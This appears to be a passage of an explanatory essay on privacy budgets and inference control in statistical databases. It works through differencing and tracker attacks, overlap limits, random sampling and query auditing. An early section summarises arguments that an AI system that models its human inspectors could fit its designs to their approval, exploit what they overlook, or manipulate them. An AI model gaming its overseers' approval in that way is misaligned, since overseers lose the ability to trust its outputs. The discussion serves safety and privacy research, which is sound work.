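# Privacy budgets for cumulative disclosure: from auditing statistical databases to limiting what an AI solver infers about its users

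## Who is protected from whom, and why would anyone limit what a solver learns?

A statistical database is a collection of records about people, used to answer questions about groups rather than individuals. A census office might use one to publish average incomes by district, and a hospital might use one to count the patients over sixty it treated last winter. But each answer depends on individual records, and someone who gathers enough answers can sometimes deduce what a single record contains. Statisticians and computer scientists have tried to prevent this for more than half a century. One method they developed is the privacy budget, which assigns each answer a numerical privacy loss and caps the total. Researchers call the mathematical framework behind such budgets differential privacy.

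The curator is the trusted party that holds the records and answers questions about them. An analyst is anyone who asks questions and sees the answers. Most analysts are presumably honest, but the curator cannot tell which are not, so the theory treats every analyst as a possible adversary. The invented staff database below has ten records.

| Name | Department | Sex | Age | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
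| Ahmed | Engineering | M | 34 | 62,000 |
| Brandt | Engineering | M | 41 | 71,000 |
| Costa | Engineering | F | 29 | 58,000 |
| Dubois | Engineering | M | 52 | 80,000 |
| Evans | Sales | F | 38 | 49,000 |
| Fischer | Sales | M | 45 | 55,000 |
| Greco | Sales | F | 31 | 46,000 |
| Hansen | Accounts | F | 57 | 66,000 |
| Ito | Accounts | M | 26 | 41,000 |
| Jensen | Accounts | F | 48 | 60,000 |

An analyst queries this database by stating a condition, such as "Engineering and male", and asking for a count, a sum or an average over the records that satisfy it. Those records are the query set. The curator does not accept questions that identify a person by name.

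Access control decides who may read a record. *Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979), a survey of computer safeguards, describes a common way to build it. The system keeps a restriction R for each user, and when the user asks for records that satisfy a condition C, the system treats the request as "C AND R". Rules of this kind can give a hospital doctor a patient's full record and limit an administrator to statistical summaries, an example used in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983). Inference control, by contrast, limits what someone can deduce from answers that the access rules permit.

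Suppose an administrator at the invented firm may see only totals. She asks for the total salary in Engineering and receives 271,000, then asks for the total for the men in that department and receives 213,000. The queries cover groups of four and three people, and no access rule forbids either. But Costa is the only woman in the department, so the difference of 58,000 is her salary. Denning and Schlorer make the same point with a lone female professor in an electrical engineering department.

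Early researchers did not expect inference control to prevent all disclosure. Denning and Denning argued that every answer carries some information out of the database, so the sensible aim is to make a compromise require a lot of computer time or money. A privacy budget measures the loss to the people in the records rather than the effort required of the attacker, but it also assumes that some disclosure is unavoidable.

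### The solver in the analyst's place

Domingo-Ferrer (2007), in *A Three-Dimensional Conceptual Framework for Database Privacy*, distinguishes three kinds of privacy: that of respondents, whom the records describe; that of owners, who do not want to give their data away; and that of users, whose queries can reveal things about them. He points out that protecting respondents can conflict with protecting users. Inference controls for interactive databases assume that the owner sees each query exactly, because the owner must check whether a series of queries isolates one record. Users therefore have no privacy unless the owner masks the data beforehand.

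In August 2006, AOL put search logs on a research website, and the public learned how much a series of queries can reveal. The logs contained 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, with a number in place of each account's name, according to a complaint by the World Privacy Forum (2006). User No. 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Reporters used these searches to identify Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, according to their story, excerpted in the blog post *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006). She told them that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends, according to The New York Times' *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (2006). A stranger with the log could therefore have identified her and still misjudged her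 health.

An AI system that takes in problems and returns solutions (a solver) receives a stream of this kind, usually in more detail than people type into a search box. The person who brings the problems is the asker. The solver is in the analyst's position because each problem it receives can reveal private information about the asker, just as each answer from the staff database could reveal private information in the records.

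Costa could also reveal her salary through her own questions to a solver. She asks it for a duty rota for her firm's four-person engineering department. A week later she asks how maternity pay works, and a month after that what mortgage a salary of 58,000 will support. Anyone who could link the three problems, and who had the firm's staff list without the salaries, could use the first to narrow the asker to four people, the second to identify Costa, and the third to learn her salary. The inference fails if she asked about maternity pay for a friend. The curator of the staff database could have refused one of the administrator's questions, but there may be nobody between Costa and the solver to limit what it learns. Any protection would have to run on her own machine or in a trusted service between the two.

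### Why a less informed solver might be safer

Ordinary privacy is reason enough to care what a solver learns about its users. Some AI safety researchers have a further reason, which concerns the people who have to check a system's work. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* about advanced AI designs that contain "human models", meaning learned models of what people prefer, approve of or think.

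Their main example is a city that wants an AI system to design its mass transit. The engineers first run the system on fake city data and inspect the designs, which come with metrics and supporting arguments and look reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the system has a model of people like them. If it has information about transit but none about its inspectors, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good design. If it also models what inspectors approve of, it may have fitted its designs to their approval at the expense of good transit.

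Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate designs are good, and inspectors approve 18 of those. If they also approve 8 of the 80 bad designs, an approved design is good with probability 18/26, about 69 per cent. If a system that has learned what inspectors overlook instead gets 60 of the bad designs approved, the probability falls to 18/78, about 23 per cent. The inspectors cannot detect this drop from the approvals alone.

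Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty. The more mutual information a system's outputs share with the judgement of its auditors, the less independent the audit. A system without human models does not escape entirely. Engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system will, over many rounds, favour versions whose faults they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure weaker, because it acts from outside the system and less often. Still, a solver that sees the rejections learns a little about its inspectors from each one.

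The other worry is manipulation. A good psychological model of people makes it easier to guess which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think a design that models humans accurately is very close to one that manipulates them. A bug that makes a system maximise the wrong thing, such as a reversed sign, also probably does more harm if the objective concerns human preferences than if it concerns puzzles.

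Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that developers could avoid all this by giving the system only abstract work. They write that even tasks that look independent of people leak at least a little about the motives behind them, and that puzzles contain information about their designers, especially puzzles that encode some more obviously human problem. They mention this only in passing, but it matters here because it means a solver can learn about people from the problems themselves.

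Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is conceptual. They report no experiment and say that they do not intend their arguments to be decisive. Their concern also differs from Costa's. They worry about knowledge of humans in general, and a system that learned from human text and video has a great deal of that before anyone brings it a problem. They suggest that training in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to produce such knowledge. A limit on what problems disclose cannot remove what the solver learned in training. The limit could matter most for a solver trained on little human data, such as a theorem prover that learned from self-generated mathematics. If a solver already knows a lot about humans, the limit could at best keep it from learning who is asking and what this asker or this auditor tends to overlook. Those details are useful to a manipulator, so the limit would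 still have some value, but it would do less than Kumar and Garrabrant want.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers a similar precaution for a narrower purpose. Developers who train a system to answer questions hope it will learn to answer honestly, but it may instead learn to predict what a human would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. Both can score equally well in training. If the system knew too little about people to predict what they would say, honest answering might be easier to learn.

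Christiano then argued mostly against the idea. He said the environment will leak information about people anyway, because human artefacts show how their makers think. Training on questions and answers alone may reveal enough for the system to infer how humans see the world. He also distrusts any safety method that relies on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner, which he compares to "security through obscurity". He allowed that moderate leakage might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable, and that he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

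A comment under Christiano's post describes the difficulty of measuring whether a system has kept a fact out of its internal states. One can train an adversary to extract the fact, but this test works only if the adversary doesn't already know it, and every adversary can learn what humans are like. Nor can anyone estimate the mutual information directly, because that would require repeating the whole training in worlds where humans are different. The difficulty is less severe for a single asker. Costa could have brought a different problem, or none, and one can compare what the solver would have seen in each case, which is the kind of comparison differential privacy is based on.

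### The case for letting the system learn about people

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the fullest debate on this question, between Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Shah's main objection is that keeping a system ignorant of people means giving up much of the supervision of how it reasons. People who supervise its reasoning, and not only its results, teach it about themselves, because it has to learn what satisfies them. Shah expects such supervision to reduce the risk a good deal. He also doubts that the ignorance would last, because a far more capable system with goals might seek resources, which would give it a strong reason to study the humans around it.

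Shah also objects on grounds of performance. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the behaviours a system could have, so ten bits leave one in 1,024. Shah argues that the most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, and that such systems will understand people very well. Developers who withhold this information get a less useful product, and their competitors need not do the same. Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded that it is unclear how to specify useful tasks without human models, or how solving a task such as theorem proving would lead to a good future.

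Garrabrant replies that a system that never reasons about people might be easier to watch, even if it is harder to build. He suggests that with perhaps twenty years of work, overseers could learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he has no such hope for telling legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. He does not claim to know that avoiding reasoning about people is safer overall. He argues that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk and that researchers have neglected his.

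The conversation did not settle the disagreement, but Shah changed his mind on one point. He had thought that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task and hardly on how people train it. He came to accept that supervising the system's reasoning adds a lot of human information when the task is physics (tenfold, he said, though he admitted making up the number), but almost none when the task is sales or marketing. If so, an account of what a solver learns has to include the feedback it receives as well as the problems.

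Shah also insisted that human modelling is a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. Kumar and Garrabrant had called it a "configuration bit", meaning that a system should either model humans very well or not model them at all. A budget makes sense only if the settings in between are worth having, so Shah's framing is more helpful here, even though he is the sceptic. Budgets are most promising where a good solution needs few facts about the asker, as in physics and engineering, which are also the fields towards which Shah would steer AI development. A solver that writes sales letters would write bad ones under a tight cap.

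Neither of them offers a unit for measuring disclosure. If each problem and each correction reveals a little about a person, we need to measure how much, and how the amounts add up over a thousand problems from the same person. Curators of statistical databases faced this difficulty first, because answers that were harmless individually could be revealing together. Differential privacy let them track the total privacy loss. Can a limit on that total also restrict what a solver infers about the people who bring it problems?

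## How do harmless statistics reveal one person's record?

The administrator learned Costa's salary by subtracting the total for the men in Engineering from the total for the whole department. This method, called a differencing attack, works when one query set contains the other plus a single record, because all the other values cancel out. Averages are no safer than totals, since multiplying an average by the count gives the total.

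An obvious defence is to refuse questions about very small groups. The curator picks a minimum size k and does not answer if fewer than k records satisfy the condition. But very large groups are just as dangerous. The total salary of all ten employees is 588,000, and the total for everyone except the women in Engineering is 530,000. The difference is again Costa's 58,000. The curator therefore needs an upper limit as well, and the full rule, known as query-set-size control, is to answer a query q(C) only if

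k ≤ |C| ≤ N − k,

where |C| is the number of records that satisfy the condition C and N is the number of records in the database. With N = 10 and k = 2, the curator answers queries about two to eight people. The administrator's queries covered four people and three, so the rule would not have stopped her.

### Trackers

Her attack is a simple case of a method that Jan Schlorer worked out in the 1970s. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, describe it and then extend it. Suppose an analyst knows that a condition C fits exactly one person, and can split it into two parts so that C = A AND B. Let T = A AND NOT B. Everyone in A either satisfies B or does not, so

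q(C) = q(A) − q(T).

For Costa, A is "Engineering", B is "female" and T is "Engineering and male". Schlorer called T a tracker, because it helps the analyst to track down further facts about the person. He used it with counts. To test whether Costa also has some characteristic a, the analyst computes

count(C AND a) = count(T OR (A AND a)) − count(T).

If a is "under 30", the first count on the right covers everyone in Engineering who is male or under 30, which is four people. Subtracting the three men leaves one, so Costa is under 30.

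A larger k does not necessarily help. If the curator of the staff database sets k = 4, she answers only queries about four, five or six people and refuses the total for the three men in Engineering. The analyst can get around this by adding the same irrelevant records to both queries. The total for Engineering plus the two women in Accounts is 397,000, and the total for the men in Engineering plus the same two women is 339,000. The difference, 58,000, is Costa's salary. At this setting the curator also refuses most questions a manager would want to ask.

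To use an individual tracker, the analyst must already know enough about the target to isolate her, and must find a new tracker for each new target. With m known characteristics, there are about 2^m ways to split the condition. Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. With ten characteristics, the search takes at most 1,024 queries.

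Denning and colleagues removed the need for a separate tracker for each person. A general tracker is any condition T whose query set has between 2k and N − 2k records. With it, the analyst can compute the answer to any query that the curator refuses because its query set is too small:

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

We can see why by dividing the database into four parts. Let u be the total for records that satisfy both C and T, v for those that satisfy only C, w for those that satisfy only T, and x for the rest. The first two queries add up to (u + v + w) + (u + v + x), which counts the records in C twice and all the others once. The last two add up to u + v + w + x, which counts every record once. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves u + v, which is q(C).

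The curator will answer all four queries. T has at least 2k records, so "C or T" does as well. "C or T" has at most |C| + |T| records, which is less than N − k because |C| is below k and |T| is at most N − 2k. The same argument holds with "not T" in place of T, because the size of "not T" also lies between 2k and N − 2k.

Suppose the administrator knows only that Hansen is the one employee over 55, not which department Hansen works in. With k = 2, a general tracker must match between four and six records, so "Engineering", which matches four, can serve as one.

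| Query | Records | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Over 55, or in Engineering | 5 | 337,000 |
| Over 55, or not in Engineering | 6 | 317,000 |
| In Engineering | 4 | 271,000 |
| Not in Engineering | 6 | 317,000 |

The counts give 5 + 6 − 4 − 6 = 1, which confirms that the condition fits one person. The salaries give 337,000 + 317,000 − 271,000 − 317,000 = 66,000. Two of the rows are identical because Hansen works outside Engineering, but the administrator did not need to know that to carry out the attack.

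The last two queries are the same for every target, so she asks them once. After that, each refused statistic takes at most four more queries. Two are enough if the refused query set is too small. If it is too large, she applies the same identity to its complement and subtracts the result from the overall total.

Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker always exists if N is at least 4k and the available conditions can divide the records into at least 2k + 1 separate classes. The proof selects 4k records, with at least one from each class. A short argument about whole numbers then shows that some of the classes together contain exactly 2k of the selected records. Joining those classes with OR gives a condition that covers at least 2k records and leaves out at least 2k, as a general tracker must.

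Few databases worth querying fail this test. The staff database needs five classes when k = 2, and department and sex alone give six. A firm with 10,000 employees and k = 100 would need 201 classes, and ages from 20 to 64, two sexes and three departments give 270 if the firm employs someone in every combination. Finding a tracker is also easy. Schlorer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99 per cent of the possible query sets are general trackers, so an analyst could find one by guessing. Real categories are rarely so even, and Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases.

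The curator can rule out general trackers by setting k above N/4. If k is at most N/3, an analyst may still be able to use a pair of conditions called a double tracker, which takes at most seven queries per target. Individual trackers usually exist even when k is above N/3, as in the example with k = 4.

### Limits on overlap

Analysts do not always need two groups that differ by one person, so limiting how many members the groups share may not prevent disclosure. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) gives the example of an invented table of nine political donors, which analysts can query only for total contributions by industry, party, region or degree of favouritism from the administration. Each of the twelve totals covers exactly three donors, but solving them as simultaneous equations gives every donor's exact contribution.

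Dobkin and colleagues then ask how many queries an attack needs if the curator restricts overlap. In their model, the analyst may ask for the sum of any k records, no two queries may share more than r records, and the analyst already knows l of the values. Learning one more value takes at least

1 + (k − (l + 1))/r

queries. The reason is that every other unknown value has to cancel, and a value can cancel only if it appears in at least two queries. The first query brings in k records. Up to l of those may be values the analyst knows and one may be the target, so at least k − (l + 1) have to appear again. Each later query can repeat at most r of them.

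With k = 100, r = 10 and no prior knowledge, the minimum is 11 queries. If the analyst already knows 49 of the values, the minimum falls to 6. Adam and Wortmann (1989) surveyed the methods for protecting such databases and concluded that, for typical k and r, the bound does not hinder an analyst in practice.

A strict limit gives more protection. With k = 100 and r = 1, an analyst without prior knowledge needs at least 100 queries, and Dobkin and colleagues construct an attack that takes 199 on a database of at least 9,901 records. They also prove that no sequence of such queries can reveal a value exactly in a database with fewer than 5,050 records.

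The curator can give this guarantee only by answering very few queries. Suppose the database has 1,000 records and the first query uses 100 of them. The second may repeat only one, so it must include at least 99 new records, the third at least 98, and so on. Eleven queries would need 1,045 records, so the curator can answer at most ten before she has to refuse all others of this kind permanently.

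The questions people ask in practice overlap far more than this. Denning and Schlorer point out that releasing a statistic for the whole database rules out most others, because every smaller group lies inside it. In an example from Adam and Wortmann, a hospital could not publish figures both for all its patients and for those who receive a particular treatment. A separate limit for each user also does not stop two users from pooling their answers. A single limit for all users would, but they would then have to share the ten queries.

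### Random samples

In all these attacks, the analyst knows exactly which records went into each answer. Denning (1980), in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposes to remove that knowledge by random sampling. The system keeps each record that satisfies a condition with probability p and computes the statistic from the records it kept. For a count, it divides the number kept by p to correct for the missing records. The wording of the condition determines the sample, so an analyst who repeats a question word for word gets the same answer. A different condition draws a different sample, even if it matches almost the same records.

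A count of n people then has a typical error (standard deviation) of

√(n(1 − p)/p).

With p = 0.9375 and n = 100, the typical error in a count is about 2.6 people, which hardly matters to a statistician. An analyst who subtracts a count of 99 from a count of 100 is looking for a difference of one, but the typical error in that difference is about 3.6.

Denning tested trackers against this control on simulated databases of 100, 500 and 1,000 records, with 50 attacks on each. At a sampling probability of p = 0.9375, estimates of how often the target's characteristics occurred were wrong by 222, 448 and 759 per cent on average. The error grew with database size because the trackers covered about half the records, and larger groups have larger absolute sampling errors. The curator still needs a minimum group size to protect very small groups, since a lone record stays in the sample about 94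 per cent of the time at this setting. A later probabilistic analysis, *Microdata disclosure limitation in statistical databases*, found that neither the size rule nor random sampling gives adequate security alone.

The weakness of random sampling is that an analyst can ask the same question in different words. "Male and at least 50" describes the same people as "not female and not under 50". The analyst can also add a condition that nobody satisfies, such as "or male and pregnant". Each version draws a new sample. Some answers come out too high and others too low, and the errors tend to cancel when the analyst averages them. The typical error of an average of m answers is

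√(n(1 − p)/(pm)),

so four times as many questions halve it. To find a count to within one record, Denning requires a 95 per cent confidence interval no more than one record wide. Such an interval is 3.92 times the typical error in width, so the analyst needs

m ≥ 3.92² × n(1 − p)/p, or roughly 15n(1 − p)/p.

For a group of 30 and p = 0.5, that is more than 450 versions of the question. For a group of 100, it is more than 1,500 at p = 0.5 but only about 100 at p = 0.9375, which gives honest users more accurate answers. Learning a salary takes more queries. Denning estimated that an analyst using a tracker to learn one person's salary to within 10 per cent would need over 12,800 estimates of the average for a group of 100 at p = 0.5. She thought someone working by hand could not make this many queries, but conceded that a computer might generate them systematically.

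The system could make rewording useless by choosing the sample according to which records are in the query set. This would take two passes through the records, one to identify the set and one to draw the sample. But an analyst can still divide the group. The number of women in the database is the number of women under 20 plus the number aged 20 or over, and it is also the number in Engineering plus the number elsewhere. Each division gives a new estimate of the same total with new errors, and averaging the estimates reduces the error. To counter this, Denning suggested monitoring users' queries for systematic attacks.

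## Can a database refuse the dangerous questions?

Rules about group size and overlap depend only on the form of a query, so they block many harmless questions and still fail to stop trackers. Query auditing is more selective because it takes earlier answers into account. The curator logs the questions she has answered, and when a new one arrives, she works out what the analyst could deduce from all the answers together. If the analyst could deduce someone's exact salary, the curator refuses. Otherwise she gives the exact answer.

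Chin and Özsoyoğlu published a method of this kind for sums, called Audit Expert, in 1982. Adam and Wortmann, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, describe how it works. Each answer gives the analyst a linear equation

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_L x_L = d,

where L is the number of records, xᵢ is the salary of person i, and d is the answer. The coefficient aᵢ is 1 if person i is in the query set and 0 otherwise. The program stores the coefficients as rows of a matrix and simplifies them by row reduction, the usual way of solving simultaneous equations. If some combination of rows leaves a single person with a non-zero coefficient, the analyst can calculate that person's salary.

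Suppose an analyst of the staff database asks for three salary totals in Accounts.

| Query | Hansen | Ito | Jensen | Total salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0 | 1 | 126,000 |
| Under 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 101,000 |
| Under 30 or over 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 107,000 |

Each query covers two people, and any two queries share only one person, so a minimum size of two and an overlap limit of one would allow them all. Audit Expert answers the queries about women and about people under 50, because no combination of those two rows isolates anyone. When the analyst asks about people under 30 or over 50, the program subtracts both stored rows from the new one:

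(1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, −2).

Only Jensen is left, so the program refuses. If it had answered, the analyst could have done the same subtraction with the totals and got −120,000, which is −2 times Jensen's salary. That would have revealed Jensen's salary of 60,000, and from it the salaries of Hansen and Ito.

If a new row reduces to zeros, the analyst could already calculate the answer, so the program can safely give it. Every other answer adds an independent row, and L independent rows would expose everybody. The curator of the staff database can therefore give at most nine independent totals, however long she keeps the service open.

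Checking a new query means comparing a row of L entries with up to L − 1 stored rows, so the time grows with L². That is about a hundred steps for ten employees and a trillion for a million records. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, considered this too slow for online analytical processing, the business software that summarises large stores of data within seconds. The audit can start only when the query arrives, so users have to wait. Auditing is no easier if the curator also wants to prevent close estimates of a value. In 2009, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* still described the existing methods for that task as needing a lot of time and memory.

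Auditing takes much less computation if analysts may ask only about consecutive records in one fixed order, such as age. If the employees stand in a line in that order, there is a gap before each person and one after the last. A total for a stretch of the line links the gap where the stretch begins to the gap where it ends. An analyst can calculate someone's salary if and only if a chain of these links joins the gaps on either side of that person. For example, Greco is the third-youngest employee, after Ito and Costa. Totals for the youngest two and the youngest three begin at the same gap, so together they link the gaps on either side of Greco and reveal her salary of 46,000. Adam and Wortmann report that this check takes time proportional to L while the log holds fewer than L queries.

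### Yes-or-no data

Row reduction assumes that a value could be any number at all. But many sensitive facts are yes or no, such as whether someone has a particular illness, and an analyst who knows this can deduce more. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives three equations that show the difference. In terms of the staff database, suppose the firm records a 1 for each employee who has taken sick leave this year and a 0 for the others. An analyst obtains three counts:

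Ahmed + Brandt + Dubois = 1

Brandt + Costa = 1

Ahmed + Costa = 1

Audit Expert would allow all of these, since the equations have infinitely many solutions in ordinary numbers and no entry is the same in all of them. But if every entry must be 0 or 1, there is only one solution. Ahmed and Brandt must have the same entry, because each of their entries adds up to 1 with Costa's. They cannot both have a 1, or the count for the three men would be at least 2. So they both have a 0, and Costa and Dubois took sick leave.

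Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan asked in 2000 how hard it is to detect this kind of exposure. Their auditing problem starts with n unknowns x₁, …, xₙ, each either 0 or 1, a list of groups S₁, …, Sₘ, and the total bⱼ of the unknowns in each group. Person i is exposed if xᵢ has the same value in every assignment of zeros and ones that fits all the totals. They proved that deciding whether anyone is exposed is coNP-complete. If nobody is exposed, a short proof can show it by giving, for each person, two assignments that fit the totals but differ in that person's entry. But no method can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This result concerns the worst case, and many particular logs may be easy to check.

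Jonsson and Krokhin (2008), in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases*, ask whether a given person's entry is exposed. A method for answering this would also answer the original question of whether anyone's entry is exposed, by checking each person in turn. They prove in a few lines that their question is hard, starting from a problem known to be NP-complete. Given a list of groups of three people, the problem is to decide whether each person can be assigned a 0 or a 1 so that every group has exactly one 1.

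A small variation on their argument shows that truthful answers do not make the task easier. If the same extra person, say Hansen, is added to every group in the puzzle and the curator reports a count of 1 for each enlarged group, Hansen could have the 1 and everyone else a 0. Her entry is safe only if the counts also allow her to have a 0, which requires exactly one 1 in each original group of three. So an auditor that could always tell whether Hansen is exposed could solve every such puzzle.

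Counts for pairs are easy to audit. A count of 1 means the two entries are opposite, and any other count exposes both, so the auditor only has to follow the chains of pairs. Questions about whether anyone in a group has a 1 are also easy. A "no" reveals that every member has a 0, and a "yes" exposes someone only if other answers rule out everyone else in the group. Kleinberg and colleagues found an efficient method for counts over consecutive records in a single ordering, but showed the problem becomes hard again when analysts can ask about ranges of two attributes at once, such as age and length of service.

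Jonsson and Krokhin classified every type of query over attributes with finitely many values as easy or hard to audit. Their proof of hardness relied on a conjecture about constraint problems, which Bulatov and Zhuk independently proved in 2017. Jonsson and Krokhin also considered a stricter auditor that refuses to let an analyst narrow a value down to K possibilities. For some types of query, this auditor's check is easy for one K and coNP-complete for K + 1.

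A curator can avoid the hard computation by refusing more queries than necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed an auditor that looks for pairs of people who belong to exactly the same query sets, where one has a 0 and the other a 1. Swapping their entries would change none of the answers, so the analyst cannot tell which of them has the 1. If everyone has such a partner, nobody is exposed, but the auditor has to read the secret entries to find the pairs.

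### A refusal is also an answer

An auditor for yes-or-no data that judged by the question alone would have to refuse every count, because any count might equal the size of the group and so expose every member. Shmatikov therefore suggests that the auditor consider the actual values. But its refusals then depend on secret data, and an analyst who knows the rule can use a refusal to infer something about that data. *Simulatable Auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies this problem.

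Suppose an analyst asks for the largest of three secret numbers, a, b and c, and learns that it is 9. She then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 9, the auditor can answer, because either a or b might be the 9 and c could be any number up to 9. If it is lower, say 7, the auditor must refuse, because the answer would reveal that c is 9. But since the auditor refuses only when c is 9, the analyst can infer c from the refusal, although she does not learn the larger of a and b.

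Refusals can reveal even more when analysts may mix different types of query. In an example on Shmatikov's slides, which he credits to Nissim, the sum of three numbers is 15 and the auditor refuses to give their maximum. The maximum would expose someone only if all three numbers were equal, so the analyst can infer from the refusal that each is 5.

Another of Nissim's examples uses only sums. Three values d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the analyst from placing any of them in an interval one unit wide. She asks for d₁ + d₂, and the auditor refuses. She can infer from the refusal that the sum is close to 0 or 200, so d₁ and d₂ are both at most 1 or both at least 99. She then asks for d₂ + d₃. An auditor that logs only answers, not refusals, allows the query and replies 50. This rules out a d₂ of 99 or more, so she now knows all three values to within one unit: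 d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ lies between 49 and 50.

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is to make refusals predictable. In simulatable auditing, the decision to refuse depends only on the new question and on earlier questions and answers, all of which the analyst already has. She could run the same procedure herself, so she learns nothing about the data from a refusal. Suppose she has already been told that max(a, b, c) = 9 and now asks for max(a, b). The auditor considers every possible answer. An answer of 7 would reveal that c = 9, so the auditor refuses whatever the true answer is.

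A simulatable auditor also refuses some questions whose answers would do no harm. If a, b and c are equally likely to be the highest number, revealing max(a, b) would be harmless two times out of three, but the auditor still withholds it. This problem is much worse with yes-or-no data. A new count could always equal the size of its group unless earlier answers rule that out, so a simulatable auditor that guards against every exact disclosure would refuse the very first count.

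Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also considered auditors that tolerate a small risk. Such an auditor assumes a probability distribution for the data and generates many databases that fit the earlier answers. It refuses the query if, in more than a small share of these databases, the new answer would shift the odds on someone's value too far. The decision remains simulatable, but the protection now depends on the assumed distribution. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) extended this approach to maximum and minimum queries.

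Audit Expert is older but already satisfies the condition. It refused the query about people under 30 or over 50 based on the coefficients alone, without using the total of 107,000. If salaries could be any number, its refusals would reveal nothing. Nabar and colleagues also found that auditing sums on large databases requires few refusals, so how many queries a simulatable auditor must refuse depends heavily on their type. A later design, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, aims to prevent leakage through refusals when analysts mix sums, maxima, minima and deviations.

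### Several analysts and changing records

Separate logs for each user, like separate overlap limits, do not stop two users from pooling their answers. Adam and Wortmann thought it infeasible to account for such collusion, and so questioned whether auditing could work in practice. The curator could treat all users as one analyst with a single log, but then one user's questions can block another's. If someone has already received the men's total in Engineering, the personnel manager can never get the department's total, because the two together expose Costa.

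A malicious user could do this deliberately, by asking uninteresting questions until the useful ones become dangerous to answer. The curator can reserve important totals by entering them in the log before anyone else asks, but she has to know in advance which ones people will need. Chin and Özsoyoğlu proved that giving users as much harmless information as possible is an NP-complete problem, so there is no known quick way to find the best selection. Later methods, including privacy budgets, have the same difficulty. If all analysts share a budget, one of them can use it up before the others ask anything.

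Outside knowledge is a more serious weakness. Audit Expert released the totals for women in Accounts and for people in Accounts under 50 because the two answers did not reveal anyone's salary. But Ito knows his own salary, so he can subtract his 41,000 from the 101,000 for people under 50 to get Jensen's 60,000, and then subtract Jensen's salary from the women's total to get Hansen's 66,000. The curator could allow for this by adding a row for Ito's salary to her log, but she would have to know what every user has learned elsewhere.

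Adam and Wortmann point out that attackers also need outside knowledge. To solve the equations, an analyst must know exactly who belongs to each query set, which they thought was rare in practice. That seems fair for an anonymous medical database, but less so for a firm where colleagues know each other's departments and approximate ages. With simulatable auditing, the auditor still has to assume what the analyst knows beyond the logged answers, whereas differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the analyst already knows.

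Changes to the data can also reveal individual values. If an analyst asks for the firm's total payroll before and after Costa leaves, the difference is her salary. An auditor that logs the second total as a new row without Costa will refuse the query, but then the firm cannot release its payroll total after even one person leaves. If Costa gets a pay rise instead, the difference is the size of the rise, and the log needs a separate column for her new salary. Simulatable auditing does not solve these problems either. Under differential privacy, the curator can release a new total after each change, but each release adds to the privacy loss.

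### Auditing compared with other restrictions

Adam and Wortmann compared auditing with four other ways to restrict queries, including the size and overlap rules and partitioning. In partitioning, the curator divides people into fixed groups that never contain exactly one person and answers only about whole groups. Two users then gain nothing by pooling exact totals, and the curator does not need a log. When records change, she can hold back the changes until at least two affect the same group, but the statistics are out of date in the meantime.

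Census offices often use the remaining method, cell suppression, for printed tables. The curator blanks out the sensitive cells and then any others from which a reader could calculate them. In a table of the staff database by department and sex, three of the six cells contain only one person each (Costa, Fischer and Ito). These three people work in different departments, so if the table includes department totals, the curator also has to blank out the other three cells.

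| Method | Can an analyst learn an exact value? | Harmless information lost | Work per query | Suits a changing online database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum group size | Yes | High | Low | Moderately |
| Overlap limit | Yes, unless the curator answers very few queries | Very high | Very high for large databases | Moderately |
| Auditing | No | Moderate | Very high for large databases | Poorly |
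| Partitioning | No | Moderate, but very high for sparse data | Very low if the data do not change | Yes |
| Cell suppression | No | Moderate | None | No |

The ratings are Adam and Wortmann's judgements, and the "No" for auditing assumes that users neither collude nor know any salaries beforehand. None of the five methods prevents partial disclosure. The total for the women in Accounts is 126,000, so an analyst who knows that nobody at the firm earns more than 80,000 can conclude that Hansen and Jensen each earn at least 46,000. Audit Expert allows this because the analyst doesn't learn either exact salary.

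Adam and Wortmann thought it was too early to abandon auditing, but considered it practical only for a central, dedicated database with few users and one confidential attribute. They saw more promise in methods that add random errors to the records or the answers. With enough error, an analyst cannot calculate an exact value, and the curator can adjust how many queries the analyst needs for a good estimate.

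## How much noise does it take to stop reconstruction?

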